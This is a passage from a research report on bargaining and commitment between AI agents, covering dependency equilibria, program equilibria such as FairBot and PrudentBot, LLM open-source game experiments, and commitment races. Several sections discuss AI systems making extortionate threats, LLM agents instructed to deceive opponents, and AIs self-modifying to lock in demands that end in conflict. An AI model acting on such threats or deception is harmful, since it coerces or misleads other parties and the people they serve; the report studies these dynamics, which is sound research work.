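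Spohn showed that in a two-player game, any pair of actions that is at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. Treutlein extended this *folk theorem* to games with more players, private information and continuous choices. In the proof, each player believes that the others will do their part of the agreement if she does hers, and that they will play the Nash equilibrium if she does anything else. Since the agreement is at least as good for her as that equilibrium, she can't expect to gain by departing from it.

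As a corollary, the Nash solution is a dependency equilibrium when the disagreement point is a Nash equilibrium, but so are most other outcomes in the handover game and Chicken. In the handover game, the only Nash equilibrium is for both agents to keep control, so any deal with *y* between *x*/10 and 4*x* qualifies. This includes the deals chosen by all three rules, a deal in which agent 1 hands over everything and gains nothing, and a deal in which each agent hands over 1%. In Chicken, every outcome except the crash qualifies. Treutlein acknowledges that the concept does little to narrow down what the agents should believe.

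Spohn was also worried that these equilibria "seem to be causal nonsense", since neither player's choice affects the other's. He answers that the players' decision situations may have a common cause, which would correlate their choices without a causal loop. Treutlein adds that similar reasoning could correlate choices even between agents with no shared past. Either answer explains why there might be some dependence, but the theorem makes the much stronger assumption that both players hold the same beliefs about what follows from each possible choice. Treutlein considers this assumption too strong unless something like repeated play or mutual simulation produces those shared beliefs. *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems* describes simple procedures for revising beliefs that can lead players into a common dependency equilibrium, though the starting beliefs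 would still need an explanation.

### An agreed rule for the joint policy

One proposal for extending UDT is to have the agents choose a joint policy together, with a social choice rule to score the candidates. In the notation used for two agents earlier, with *d*ᵢ for the payoffs at the disagreement point, they would compute

$$(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*) = \arg\max_{\pi_1, \pi_2} W\big(EU_1(\pi_1,\pi_2) - d_1,\; EU_2(\pi_1,\pi_2) - d_2\big)$$

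and each would carry out its own part. If *W* is the product of the two gains, the result is the Nash solution. If *W* is the smaller of the two gains, it is the equal-gains solution in the handover game. *W* gives a single ranking of joint policies, as the shared utility function did in common-payoff games. However, Slepnev's proof that the best joint policy is an equilibrium doesn't carry over, because each agent still has its own utility function and may gain by leaving the joint policy.

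The argument for doing one's part anyway is that how an agent decides affects how others will want to decide. If Alice swerves in Chicken whenever she can tell that Bob will go straight, he has a reason to go straight. Suppose instead that she thinks the best joint policy is for both to swerve, and she swerves only if Bob's policy is to swerve. Then he gets 3 by swerving and 0 by going straight, so he has a reason to do his part. But the same argument works for Bob, who may have a different idea of the best joint policy.

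The main objection to the proposal is that agreeing on *W* is another bargaining problem. In the handover game, agent 1 prefers the Nash solution and agent 2 prefers equal gains. Suppose they get nothing unless they name the same rule, and they use one of the three rules to choose a rule or a lottery over rules. The Nash solution and equal gains each select themselves, while Kalai–Smorodinsky selects a lottery equivalent to *y* = 0.89, almost exactly its own deal. Agents who disagree about the rule will therefore disagree in the same way about how to choose it.

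Economists study this kind of choice as *meta-bargaining*. In *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory*, the players choose bargaining solutions as strategies, and a *mechanism* turns each pair of choices into an outcome. Under each of two earlier mechanisms, by van Damme and Chun, only one solution is a Nash equilibrium in every such game. But *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003) looks for mechanisms that favour the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in particular. A mechanism can settle which solution the players use only if they have already accepted the mechanism.

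The objection is weaker if the agents choose a rule before they know their positions. Suppose each is equally likely to become agent 1 or agent 2. The Nash solution is then worth 3 to each of them on average, Kalai–Smorodinsky 2.73 and equal gains 1.77, so both prefer the Nash solution and the conflict disappears. But an updateless agent can go back only as far as its own prior. If it is already certain in its prior that it will be agent 1, it isn't behind a veil of ignorance. Agents with different priors may also disagree about what a joint policy is worth.

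Agents could also be flexible about the rule. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* tested policies that adapt to the other party's norm and found that they cooperated significantly more. It also describes an unavoidable trade-off between reaching agreement and resisting exploitation. In the handover game, an agent 1 that accepts any of the three rules will always reach a deal, but agent 2 can then just claim to believe in equal gains. Remedies usually make such a claim leave the agent worse off, as in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, where parties who consider (12, 12) and (11, 13) fair might settle for (10, 11).

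### Threats and the disagreement point

All of these rules take the disagreement point as given. This causes no trouble in the handover game, because keeping control is both the best action for the winner and the worst it can do to the loser, so neither agent has a threat to make. Treutlein gives an example where one player does have a threat. The action names below were added for this report, and the row player's payoff comes first.

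| | Share | Take | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| Take | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

Without an agreement, each player's best move is to take, whatever the other does, so both take and get 3 each. If this outcome is the disagreement point, the Nash bargaining solution is (4, 4).

In 1953, John Nash proposed deriving the disagreement point from a game of threats. Each player commits to what it will do if talks fail, and the Nash solution then divides the gain over the outcome of those two actions. The column player's best threat here is to punish, and the row player can do no better than to take. This moves the disagreement point to (−3, 2) and the agreement to (2.5, 4.75), in which the row player always shares and the column player shares a quarter of the time. The row player gets less than the 3 it would have had without bargaining or threats. But Treutlein proves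 that an agreement of this kind is always a dependency equilibrium, so dependency equilibrium doesn't rule out extortion.

Treutlein offers two reasons to disregard the threat. First, the column player may be unable to commit to punishing, since punishing gives it 2 and taking would give it 3. Second, rational agents should perhaps refuse to give in to coercion, in which case they shouldn't count the threat when calculating their gains. The first reason doesn't apply to an updateless agent, which can easily carry out a threat that lowers its own payoff. The second might apply, but UDT doesn't settle whether the threatening agent drops its threat or the other agent drops its policy of ignoring it, as with Alice's threat against Bob the thief.

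Using the Nash equilibrium as the disagreement point would exclude threats, but it creates another difficulty with more than two players. In another of Treutlein's examples, three players get (5, 5, 15) if each pursues its own goals. Players 1 and 2 can instead work together on a shared goal and get 8 each, which leaves player 3 with 5. They aren't threatening anyone, but no feasible agreement gives them 8 each and player 3 the 15 it had at the disagreement point. The pair would therefore rather leave any agreement that respects this disagreement point.

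Treutlein suggests setting each player's disagreement payoff to the best it could secure if the others formed whatever groups they liked and chose the compromise that was worst for it, without acting against their own interests. He says this leads to a stable solution, but it doesn't in his own example. The disagreement point becomes (5, 5, 5), and the Nash solution relative to it is (7, 7, 11), but players 1 and 2 can still get 8 each by leaving.

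## Commitments between programs that can read each other

In a dependency equilibrium, each player keeps an agreement because she believes the others would break it if she did. If the players are computer programs that can read each other's code, they can check whether this is true. For example, one program can verify that another contains an instruction such as "cooperate if the other program cooperates with me".

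### The program game

In a *program game*, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the others' source code and outputs an action, and the players get the payoffs that the original game assigns to those actions. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs, one per player, in which no player would do better by submitting a different program. The payoffs are undefined if a program never stops running, so a large part of the work is designing programs that stop.

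A program of this kind is a policy that takes the other player's policy as its observation. Running the code then shows how program 2's action depends on program 1. But the definition of equilibrium still assumes that player 2 would submit the same program whatever player 1 submitted.

The result by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz that Halpern and Pass cite is a folk theorem for these games. As Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, state it, a program equilibrium can produce a given list of payoffs if and only if the list meets two conditions:

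- It is *feasible*, which means that the players can get these payoffs on average by choosing their actions independently, at random if necessary.
- It is *individually rational*, which means that each player gets at least its *minimax payoff*. This is the lowest payoff that the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible.

In Chicken, each driver's minimax payoff is 1. If the row driver always swerves and the column driver swerves with probability *q*, their expected payoffs are 1 + 2*q* and 5 − 2*q*. Varying *q* and exchanging the roles gives every split of the total of 6 that leaves each driver at least 1, so each of these splits is achievable in a program equilibrium.

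### Matching the source code

The simplest cooperative program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program's source code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot and reports that Howard and McAfee each described such a program in the 1980s. Two CliqueBots get 3 each. If one player submits anything else, the other's CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither player gains by switching.

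Tennenholtz's proof uses the same idea. Each program compares the others with an agreed text and plays its agreed strategy if they all match. If one player has submitted a different program, the other programs hold that player to its minimax payoff.

CliqueBot is fragile because it compares text and ignores behaviour. If two programmers write it with different variable names, their programs defect against each other. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but the list would cover only programs she had thought of. Two agents whose designers had never met would almost certainly fail to cooperate by this method.

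### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot, the main program in the 2014 paper, searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise. The proof must be in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express facts about what programs do. If Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

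Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. Mutual defection also looks consistent, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. The proof that they cooperate uses Löb's theorem: if Peano Arithmetic proves "if *φ* is provable, then *φ* is true", it also proves *φ*.

Let *A* be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and *B* the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Write □*A* for "*A* is provable". Peano Arithmetic can prove each of the first four steps:

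1. By the definition of FairBot, □*A* implies *B*, and □*B* implies *A*.
2. So if *A* and *B* are both provable, both are true.
3. If "*A* and *B*" is provable, *A* is provable and *B* is provable.
4. So if "*A* and *B*" is provable, "*A* and *B*" is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, "*A* and *B*" is provable, so both programs find their proofs and cooperate.

The argument also works when the two programs have different text. FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate, and so do many pairs that look for proofs in different formal systems. A practical FairBot can only check proofs up to some length *k*, but a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs gives the same result when *k* is large enough.

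Two FairBots cooperate because each needs a proof in order to cooperate. FairBot's mirror image cooperates unless it can prove that the other program defects. Two of these mirror images defect against each other, by the same argument with the actions exchanged. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settles what happens when FairBot meets its mirror image and both have the same proof limit *k*, a problem that Critch and colleagues left open in 2022. Exchanging the labels "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other and leaves the lengths of all proofs unchanged, so the two programs must take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and the mirror image cooperates. This holds for every *k* in the proof system the paper specifies, and Duclaux and colleagues checked the result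 in Lean 4, software that verifies mathematical proofs.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would give it 5 instead of 3. Barasz and colleagues fix this with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program cooperates with it and that the other program would defect against one that always defects. For the second proof, PrudentBot adds the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. Without this axiom, it couldn't prove that FairBot defects against a defector. FairBot does so only if there is no proof that the defector cooperates, and Peano Arithmetic alone can't rule out such a proof.

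### Simulating the other program

Proving how a program behaves can be difficult or impossible if the program is, for example, a large neural network. A program can instead run the other program and copy what it does. But if both do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever stops.

In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids the regress. With a small probability *ε*, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and does whatever the simulated program does. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another with probability 1 − *ε*, so the chance of at least *n* simulations is (1 − *ε*)ⁿ, which goes to zero as *n* grows. At *ε* = 0.1, there are nine simulations on average, and the chance of 100 or more is about 1 in 38,000. The last program in the chain cooperates immediately, and each program above it copies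 the one it simulated, so both players cooperate.

A program that always defects can exploit Oesterheld's program slightly, getting an average payoff of 1 + 4*ε*. Programs that defect only some of the time can do better. But with the payoffs used here, if *ε* is at most 1/3, no program averages more than 3 against it, so a pair of Oesterheld's programs is an equilibrium.

The table shows what each program does against four opponents.

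| Program | Exact copy | Rewritten copy | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Oesterheld's program | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates with probability *ε* |

### What simulation can reach with more players

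With three players, a program that simulates both of the others may never stop, because each simulation can start two more. Cooper and colleagues show that if *ε* is below ½, the process ends with probability at most *ε*/(1 − *ε*), which is about 11% at *ε* = 0.1.

A program could instead simulate one randomly chosen player, but it might not learn enough that way. In their example, players 2 and 3 each either cooperate, which gives each of the three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can leave the payoffs alone or transfer 3 between players 2 and 3, in either direction. If player 1 leaves the payoffs alone and the others cooperate, everyone gets 6.

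If player 2 alone defects, it gets 11. To make this unprofitable, player 3 has to punish player 2 by defecting as well, and player 1 has to punish it by taking 3 from it, which leaves player 2 with 5. Player 1 therefore has to know who defected first. If player 1 simulates only player 3 and sees it defect, player 3 may have been punishing player 2 for defecting in player 3's own simulation.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program decide at the start how deep its simulations will go:

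1. The program reads a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 until one is below *ε*. The count of numbers before that one, *T*, is the program's *time step*.
2. If *T* is 0, it acts immediately.
3. Otherwise it simulates all the programs at every earlier time step, by giving them the same sequence with some of the first numbers removed.
4. It then chooses an action based on the whole history of simulated actions.

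Each simulation is at an earlier time step than the program that started it, so the simulations nest at most *T* levels deep. The number of simulations still multiplies from level to level, but most are duplicates. If the programs store their results, the expected running time is polynomial in 1/*ε*.

The equilibrium payoffs these programs can achieve depend on whether they all read the same random sequence. If they do, they can achieve any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than its minimax payoff. More payoffs are feasible here than in Tennenholtz's theorem, because the players can use the shared sequence to choose a joint action by lottery.

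If each program has its own random sequence, the three-player example still works. If player 2 defects with probability *q*, it gains 5*q*, but the punishments reduce its payoff by about 6*q*(1 − *ε*), so it doesn't benefit from defecting if *ε* is below 1/6. More generally, in any game where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the players' actions, the programs can reach all feasible payoffs above the minimax level without lotteries over joint actions.

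This fails in a game about three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, they get 10 each. A pirate who defects alone runs off with 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, all three get 9, whatever the third does, but one lawyer can't stop a defector. (If several pirates defect, the first two by number get 14 each, so pirate 1 gets 14 even if the others defect in response.)

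Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability ¾, using a random number chosen so that each of the other pirates sees it defect either in every simulated round or in none. The others simulate it with their own random numbers, so each sees a defection with probability ¾, independently of the other and of what pirate 1 really does. Both therefore hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 averages 10.75, more than it gets by cooperating. With a shared sequence of random numbers, the other two see the same history and hire their lawyers together. Cooper and colleagues prove that without a shared sequence, no programs in a broad class that learn about each other only by simulation can keep all three pirates cooperating. They leave open exactly which payoffs such programs can reach.

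They also consider players in unequal positions. In one game, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. If player 1 sends it, it doubles to $6, and player 2 either keeps it all or returns $4. The programs described above can't make sending and returning an equilibrium without shared randomness, but a simpler pair of programs can. Player 2's program always returns $4. Player 1's program simulates player 2's program twice, with independent random numbers, and sends the money only if both simulations return the $4.

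Two is the smallest number of simulations that removes player 2's incentive to switch to a program that keeps everything with probability *q*. With one simulation, player 2 would expect (1 − *q*)(2 + 4*q*) from switching, which is more than 2 when *q* is small. With two, it expects (1 − *q*)²(2 + 4*q*), which is never more than 2.

### A proof-based UDT agent in Chicken

FairBot's instructions mention cooperation and defection but not payoffs. The proof-based UDT agent that a commenter on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* proposed does take its payoffs into account. Its definition is

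$$\text{UDT} = \arg\max_{a}\; \max\{u : \Box(\text{UDT} = a \Rightarrow \text{utility} \ge u)\}$$

The inner maximum is the largest lower bound *u* that the agent can prove on its utility if it takes action *a*. In Chicken, this is at least 1 for swerving. For going straight, it is 0 unless the agent can prove that the other driver will then swerve, which raises it to 5. The agent therefore swerves unless it finds such a proof.

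| Other driver's rule | UDT agent | Other driver | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never swerve | Swerves | Goes straight | 1, 5 |
| The same UDT rule | Swerves | Swerves | 3, 3 |
| Swerve if the agent goes straight | Goes straight | Swerves | 5, 1 |
| Swerve if it is provable that the agent goes straight | Goes straight | Swerves | 5, 1 |
| Swerve unless the agent would swerve for a driver who never does | Swerves | Goes straight | 1, 5 |

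The two UDT agents swerve because neither can prove that the other will swerve. They run the same program, so if one had such a proof, the other would too. Both would then go straight, which would make the proved statement false. A sound proof system can't prove a false statement, so neither agent can have such a proof.

Against the driver who swerves only if it can prove that the agent goes straight, the agent can reason about its own search for proofs. If the agent goes straight, it has found a proof that going straight is to its advantage. The existence of that proof is itself provable, so the other driver can prove that the agent goes straight, and will swerve. This reasoning is the proof the agent needs to go straight.

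The last row is less encouraging because the agent gives way to anyone who never swerves, and a driver who examines how it treats such people can take advantage of this. The commenter suggested that the agent would crash into an opponent who had become reckless in order to exploit it, so that doing so would gain the opponent nothing. But nothing in the formula makes the agent do this, so it also swerves for the human driver, who has far less computing power. To crash into such opponents, an agent would have to be updateless about what it had proved as well as what it had observed.

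### FairBot as a grim trigger

The essay describes FairBot as playing *grim trigger*, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever. Demski noticed that one standard way to work out what proof-based programs do looks like a series of rounds. In each round, a statement counts as provable if it has been true in every earlier round. Everything counts as provable in the first round because there are no earlier ones. FairBot therefore starts by cooperating and continues for as long as the other program has always cooperated.

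The actions stop changing after a few rounds, and these final actions are the ones the programs actually take. The table applies the method to FairBot, its mirror image and the UDT agent.

| Pair of programs | Round 1 | Round 2 | All later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot and FairBot | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| FairBot and a program that always defects | Only FairBot cooperates | Both defect | Both defect |
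| FairBot and its mirror image | Only FairBot cooperates | Only the mirror image cooperates | Only the mirror image cooperates |
| Two mirror images | Both defect | Both defect | Both defect |
| Two UDT agents in Chicken | Both go straight | Both swerve | Both swerve |

These results agree with the proofs. The third row also shows why the mirror image does badly. It counts FairBot's cooperation in round 1 as lasting evidence that FairBot won't provably defect, while FairBot keeps defecting because the mirror image defected in that round.

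A theorem links Cooper and colleagues' programs to repeated games. When the players use these programs with a shared random sequence, each player's expected payoff is *ε* times its total payoff in a repeated game that ends with probability *ε* after each round. This holds even if one player submits a different kind of program, as long as all the programs stop.

Demski took the analogy to support the view that agents have to learn in order to coordinate, though he was not confident in it. The rounds are steps in a calculation from the programs' source code, and two FairBots cooperate the first time they meet, so the analogy supports at most the view that agents have to learn about logical facts. Demski's point about equilibrium selection is stronger, because Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate but not why both players would submit FairBot.

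### Bargaining between programs

Program games make conditional commitments exact. They specify what each player knows about the other and how each action depends on the other player's program. One difficulty in specifying a formal problem was that some pairs of policies, such as "do what the other does" and "do the opposite", have no consistent outcome. As programs that simulate each other, these two would run forever. If each instead cooperates outright with probability 0.1 and otherwise simulates the other, both eventually stop. The first then cooperates about 55% of the time and the second about 50%.

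The players still have to choose their programs without seeing what the others submit, as with Demski's slips of paper. Letting the programs read each other's code also doesn't remove the bad equilibria. Duclaux and colleagues prove that any Nash equilibrium of the original game is also a program equilibrium if nobody randomises in it, since each player can submit a program that ignores its input. Two programs that always defect are therefore still in equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

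In the handover game, the folk theorem allows every deal that leaves neither agent worse off than keeping control, which is the same set that dependency equilibrium allowed. Using programs also doesn't end the standoff between an agent 1 that insists on the Nash solution and an agent 2 that insists on equal gains. If each program hands over control only when it can prove that the other meets its rule, both searches fail and neither agent gains anything, even though each program has read the other perfectly. One proposed remedy is a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how the programs play that leaves every player at least as well off as in the original game, however that game would have gone.

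Most of these programs are also written for a single game. FairBot works in the Prisoner's Dilemma because there is only one way to cooperate. In the handover game, the programmer would have to specify how large a share counts as cooperating, and a program that could do this for any game would need a built-in bargaining solution. The proof-based UDT agent takes the payoffs as input, but it does well against its copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it can prove that both will take the same action. Two agents in unequal positions don't have that easy proof.

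Real agents may also see only part of each other's programs. In a model by Duclaux and colleagues, each program receives a belief about the other program instead of its code. They prove that if each player can always change what its program does without changing what the other sees, the equilibria without randomising have the same outcomes as in the original game, so reading brings no benefit. For example, if a player can only test the other program on a fixed set of inputs, and that program can tell the real game from the tests, it can cooperate on the tests and defect in the real game. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma at levels of transparency between none and full, more transparency led to more cooperation.

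### Experiments with language models and learning agents

According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), programs in a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament could read each other's code, but analysing it was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. The organisers of a later tournament gave programs a safe way to simulate their opponents instead.

Language models can read code much better than those programs could. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player who always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time when the code had no comments or informative class names, and 84.2% of the time when every name was a meaningless string. This task is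 easier than FairBot's, because the opponent in the test is fixed and doesn't read anything.

They then had copies of another model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other. In each of ten *meta-rounds*, two agents wrote programs that played ten rounds of a game. Before writing, each agent could see the other's previous program and the results so far, and each program could also read its opponent's current code while running. They ran each pairing ten times independently. They instructed some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to use deception where it helped.

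The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 by collecting a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when the other player collects one. In both games, the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also modelled a population in which the more successful types become more common. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type, depending on its initial mix of types.

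The players' interests diverge in both games, but their positions are symmetric and it is obvious what counts as cooperation. The results also provide little evidence about program equilibrium in a single round. The programs read their opponents' code most in the first meta-round and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved towards simple strategies such as tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Such a strategy depends only on the opponent's moves, so repetition may account for much of the cooperation.

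Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, used o4-mini to write the best reply to another agent's code. The model revised the two agents' programs in turn, using error messages and the payoffs each program got against the other's current one. In three small matrix games, the agents quickly found the best outcome. In one of these, the Climbing Game, each player gets 11 if both choose the first action, but each loses 30 if one chooses the second instead. The agents immediately reached the maximum total of 22. In a harder task where two agents had to collect food together, the results varied widely and got worse in the later stages.

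All three matrix games have common payoffs, and the food task was fully cooperative, so this experiment doesn't test divergent interests. The method also selects the pair of programs with the highest total payoff among those it has tried. Adding payoffs is harmless when both players want the same thing, but in Chicken or the handover game it would assume how the players should compare their utilities. The finished programs also don't read each other. The model reads the opponent's code while writing a program, so the program is a reply to a known opponent, not a conditional commitment.

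Agents can also learn to make commitments without revealing their code. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, each agent first proposes an action for itself, then sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit. If everyone commits, the proposals are binding. Otherwise, each agent acts freely. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained with this method learned to propose cooperation and commit to it, while agents trained independently without commitments learned to defect. In a game where each player could contribute to a shared fund or free-ride, groups of 2, 3, 5 and 10 agents agreed to the joint proposal more than 99% of the time.

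Mutual defection is still an equilibrium in the version with commitments. To help agents find the better equilibrium, the researchers added a training term that penalises an agent for proposals that would leave *any* agent worse off than acting freely. Agents could still refuse proposals that were bad for them, but they were not learning to propose purely out of self-interest. The contribution game results are for agents trained with this term.

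Another of their games comes closer to bargaining. In each round, both agents get 0 if they choose the same action. If they choose differently, one gets 2 and the other loses 1. No agreement about a single round can benefit both, but over 16 rounds the agents learned to take turns, so that each averaged ½ per round. Some unequal deals would also have helped both. For example, if one agent had the better role in ten rounds and the other in six, they would get 14 and 2. The equal split is unsurprising, because the two agents had mirror-image payoffs and learned in the same way. The handover game would be a harder test, because the three bargaining solutions select different deals there, and agents would have to learn which one to propose.

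## Early commitments and incompatible demands

In a program game, the players submit their programs at the same time. If they could choose when to submit, each would have a reason to submit early, because the other player would then have to take that program as given when writing their own. Any binding promise creates the same incentive to commit first.

### The commitment race

A *commitment race* is a situation in which each party gains by committing before it learns what the other has committed to. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) sets out the general problem. Its argument concerns agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how their situation came about. Such an agent threatens others whenever it expects them to give in without retaliating, and it gives in to credible threats unless doing so would harm it later through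 its reputation. Kokotajlo calls these agents both bullies and cowards. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can largely control the other, and a likely victim can protect itself only by committing even earlier to never give in.

"First" here means first in logical time rather than clock time. Kokotajlo pictures each agent learning about the others along its own timeline and giving way to the commitments it has learned about so far. Suppose Ann commits on Monday and Ben on Friday. If Ann didn't predict Ben's commitment and Ben hasn't heard of hers by Friday, neither came first, and their commitments may clash. If Ann predicted on Sunday what Ben would do and adapted to it, Ben came first, although he committed four days later.

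An agent can therefore lose its lead just by thinking about its opponent. But an agent that commits without much thought may commit to something foolish. To the objection that capable agents would see this danger, Kokotajlo replies that the race makes them commit before they are as wise as they could be. Both would be better off if they learned more first, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the other. He thinks becoming updateless doesn't avoid this problem, because it amounts to making many commitments at once, based on whatever the agent believes at that moment.

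In his main example, two AI systems each resolve early on to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. They meet many years later and go to war. This is the standoff from the handover game, except that neither system knew anything about the other when it committed to its rule.

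People seldom end up in such fights, but Kokotajlo thinks software could bind itself far more easily than a person can, by changing its own code, and could more easily prove it had done so. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and fortunately she couldn't commit to it. Still, he described his claims as "weakly held" and was not certain that the problem is big.

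### A demand game over ten units

The following demand game, which is original to this report, illustrates the race with numbers. Two parties have 10 units to divide. Each can either commit early to a demand of 6 or wait, see what the other has done and adapt. If both wait, they get 5 each. If only one commits, it gets 6 and the other accepts the remaining 4. If both commit, their demands add up to 12, so they end in conflict and get nothing.

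| | Commit to 6 | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to 6 | 0, 0 | 6, 4 |
| Wait | 4, 6 | 5, 5 |

The payoffs have the same order as in Chicken. In two of the equilibria, one party commits and the other waits. In the symmetric equilibrium, each commits with a probability *p* that makes committing and waiting equally good for the other:

$$6(1-p) = 4p + 5(1-p)$$

This gives *p* = 1/5, so the parties end in conflict 4% of the time and each expects 4.8. For any demand *d* between 5 and 10, the same calculation gives *p* = (*d* − 5)/5.

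| Early demand | Each commits with probability | Chance of conflict | Each expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/5 | 4% | 4.8 |
| 8 | 3/5 | 36% | 3.2 |
| 9 | 4/5 | 64% | 1.8 |

Both parties would prefer the demand to be low, but only the rules of the game stop them from demanding more than 6. A party who waits accepts whatever is left, and a party who commits gets nothing if the other also commits. So if the other party commits to 6 with probability 1/5 and otherwise waits, a demand of 9 would get 7.2 on average, compared with 4.8 for a demand of 6.

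The low risk of conflict at a demand of 6 also depends on accurate beliefs. Suppose each party thinks there is a 10% chance that the other will commit. Each then expects 5.4 from committing and 4.9 from waiting, so both commit and conflict is certain.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda on preventing such conflicts describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If verifying a commitment takes time, both may lock in the demand before either sees what the other has done. They could make their commitments revocable, so that each withdraws its demand if the other has made an incompatible one, but according to the agenda this may fail because a party known to withdraw invites high demands.

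The demand game supports this. Suppose two parties who both make revocable demands withdraw them and split the units equally. A revocable demand then gets 6 units against a party who waits, 5 against another revocable demand and 4 against a firm one. This is always at least as good as waiting, so nobody needs to wait. But the choice between a firm demand and a revocable one has the same payoffs as the original table, so conflict still occurs 4% of the time.

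### Bargaining without an equilibrium

In an equilibrium, each party's belief about the other is correct, but parties who hurry to commit have little chance to check their beliefs. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), Anthony DiGiovanni therefore doesn't assume that agents reach a Nash equilibrium, or even that their beliefs about each other are well calibrated.

His model divides bargaining into two phases, before and after a time *T*, which is the first time both agents know which program the other has committed to. After *T*, the programs report their demands and what each agent will do if they fail to agree. Compatible demands lead to a split, and incompatible ones lead each agent to do what it said it would. Before *T*, an agent can do three things at any moment:

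- commit to some constraint on its program, such as never accepting less than half
- open or close a channel through which it learns about the other's commitments
- prepare, for example by thinking more or by developing better ways to commit

*A high-level model of AI bargaining*, in a version that DiGiovanni edited in July 2026, explains that *T* depends on when the agents choose their programs and verify each other's, and need not be a deadline set from outside.

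The demand game simplifies all this to one chance to commit, after which a party who waited learns everything. DiGiovanni's agents can commit in stages, and their ability to commit can improve over time. But he assumes that all commitments are fully credible, that the agents have no private information, and that only two of them interact at a time, which leaves out the effects of reputation. The model restricts the agents' beliefs so little that it doesn't yet predict how bargaining will end, so it is more useful for describing the choices agents face in a commitment race.

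One of these choices is to stay ignorant on purpose. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove to Bob that she will. Meanwhile, Bob might commit to a high demand, which is worth doing only if she will hear of it and respond. She can discourage him by closing her channel until her own commitment is ready, but Bob might close his channel for the same reason.

### Whether updatelessness removes the race

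Martín Soto argued that updateless agents can fall into commitment races too. If an agent lets its action depend on its opponent's action, the opponent gains some control over what the agent does. An updateless agent that recognises this may commit to an aggressive policy before thinking further about its opponent. If several agents do this, each expecting the others to yield, they end up in conflict.

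A commenter asked how such agents could race, since each only works out a decision that its algorithm has already fixed. Soto replied that the agents don't know the decision beforehand. An agent that believed the other's choice was independent of its own would have no reason to hurry. The race begins when an agent believes that its own firmness makes the other more likely to yield, perhaps because the other is simulating it.

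Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent doesn't refuse to learn things and has no reason to fear information, because it responds to what it learns as its past self would have wanted. Learning could harm it only if some perverse agent punished it for having learned something, and that agent ought to lose by doing so.

Soto agreed about learning, and said that he had caricatured updateless agents when he described them as scared of information. His argument was about whether an agent lets its action *depend* on what it learns. The agent has to decide this from its prior, and no rule for this decision works well whatever the other agents are like. The agent also cannot learn everything first and then choose which information to use, because that choice would depend on the information, and the opponent could exploit it.

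In the demand game, a party can read the other's demand and still insist on 6, because it decided earlier to insist whatever it read. The payoffs and the risk of conflict are then the same as if it had never read the demand.

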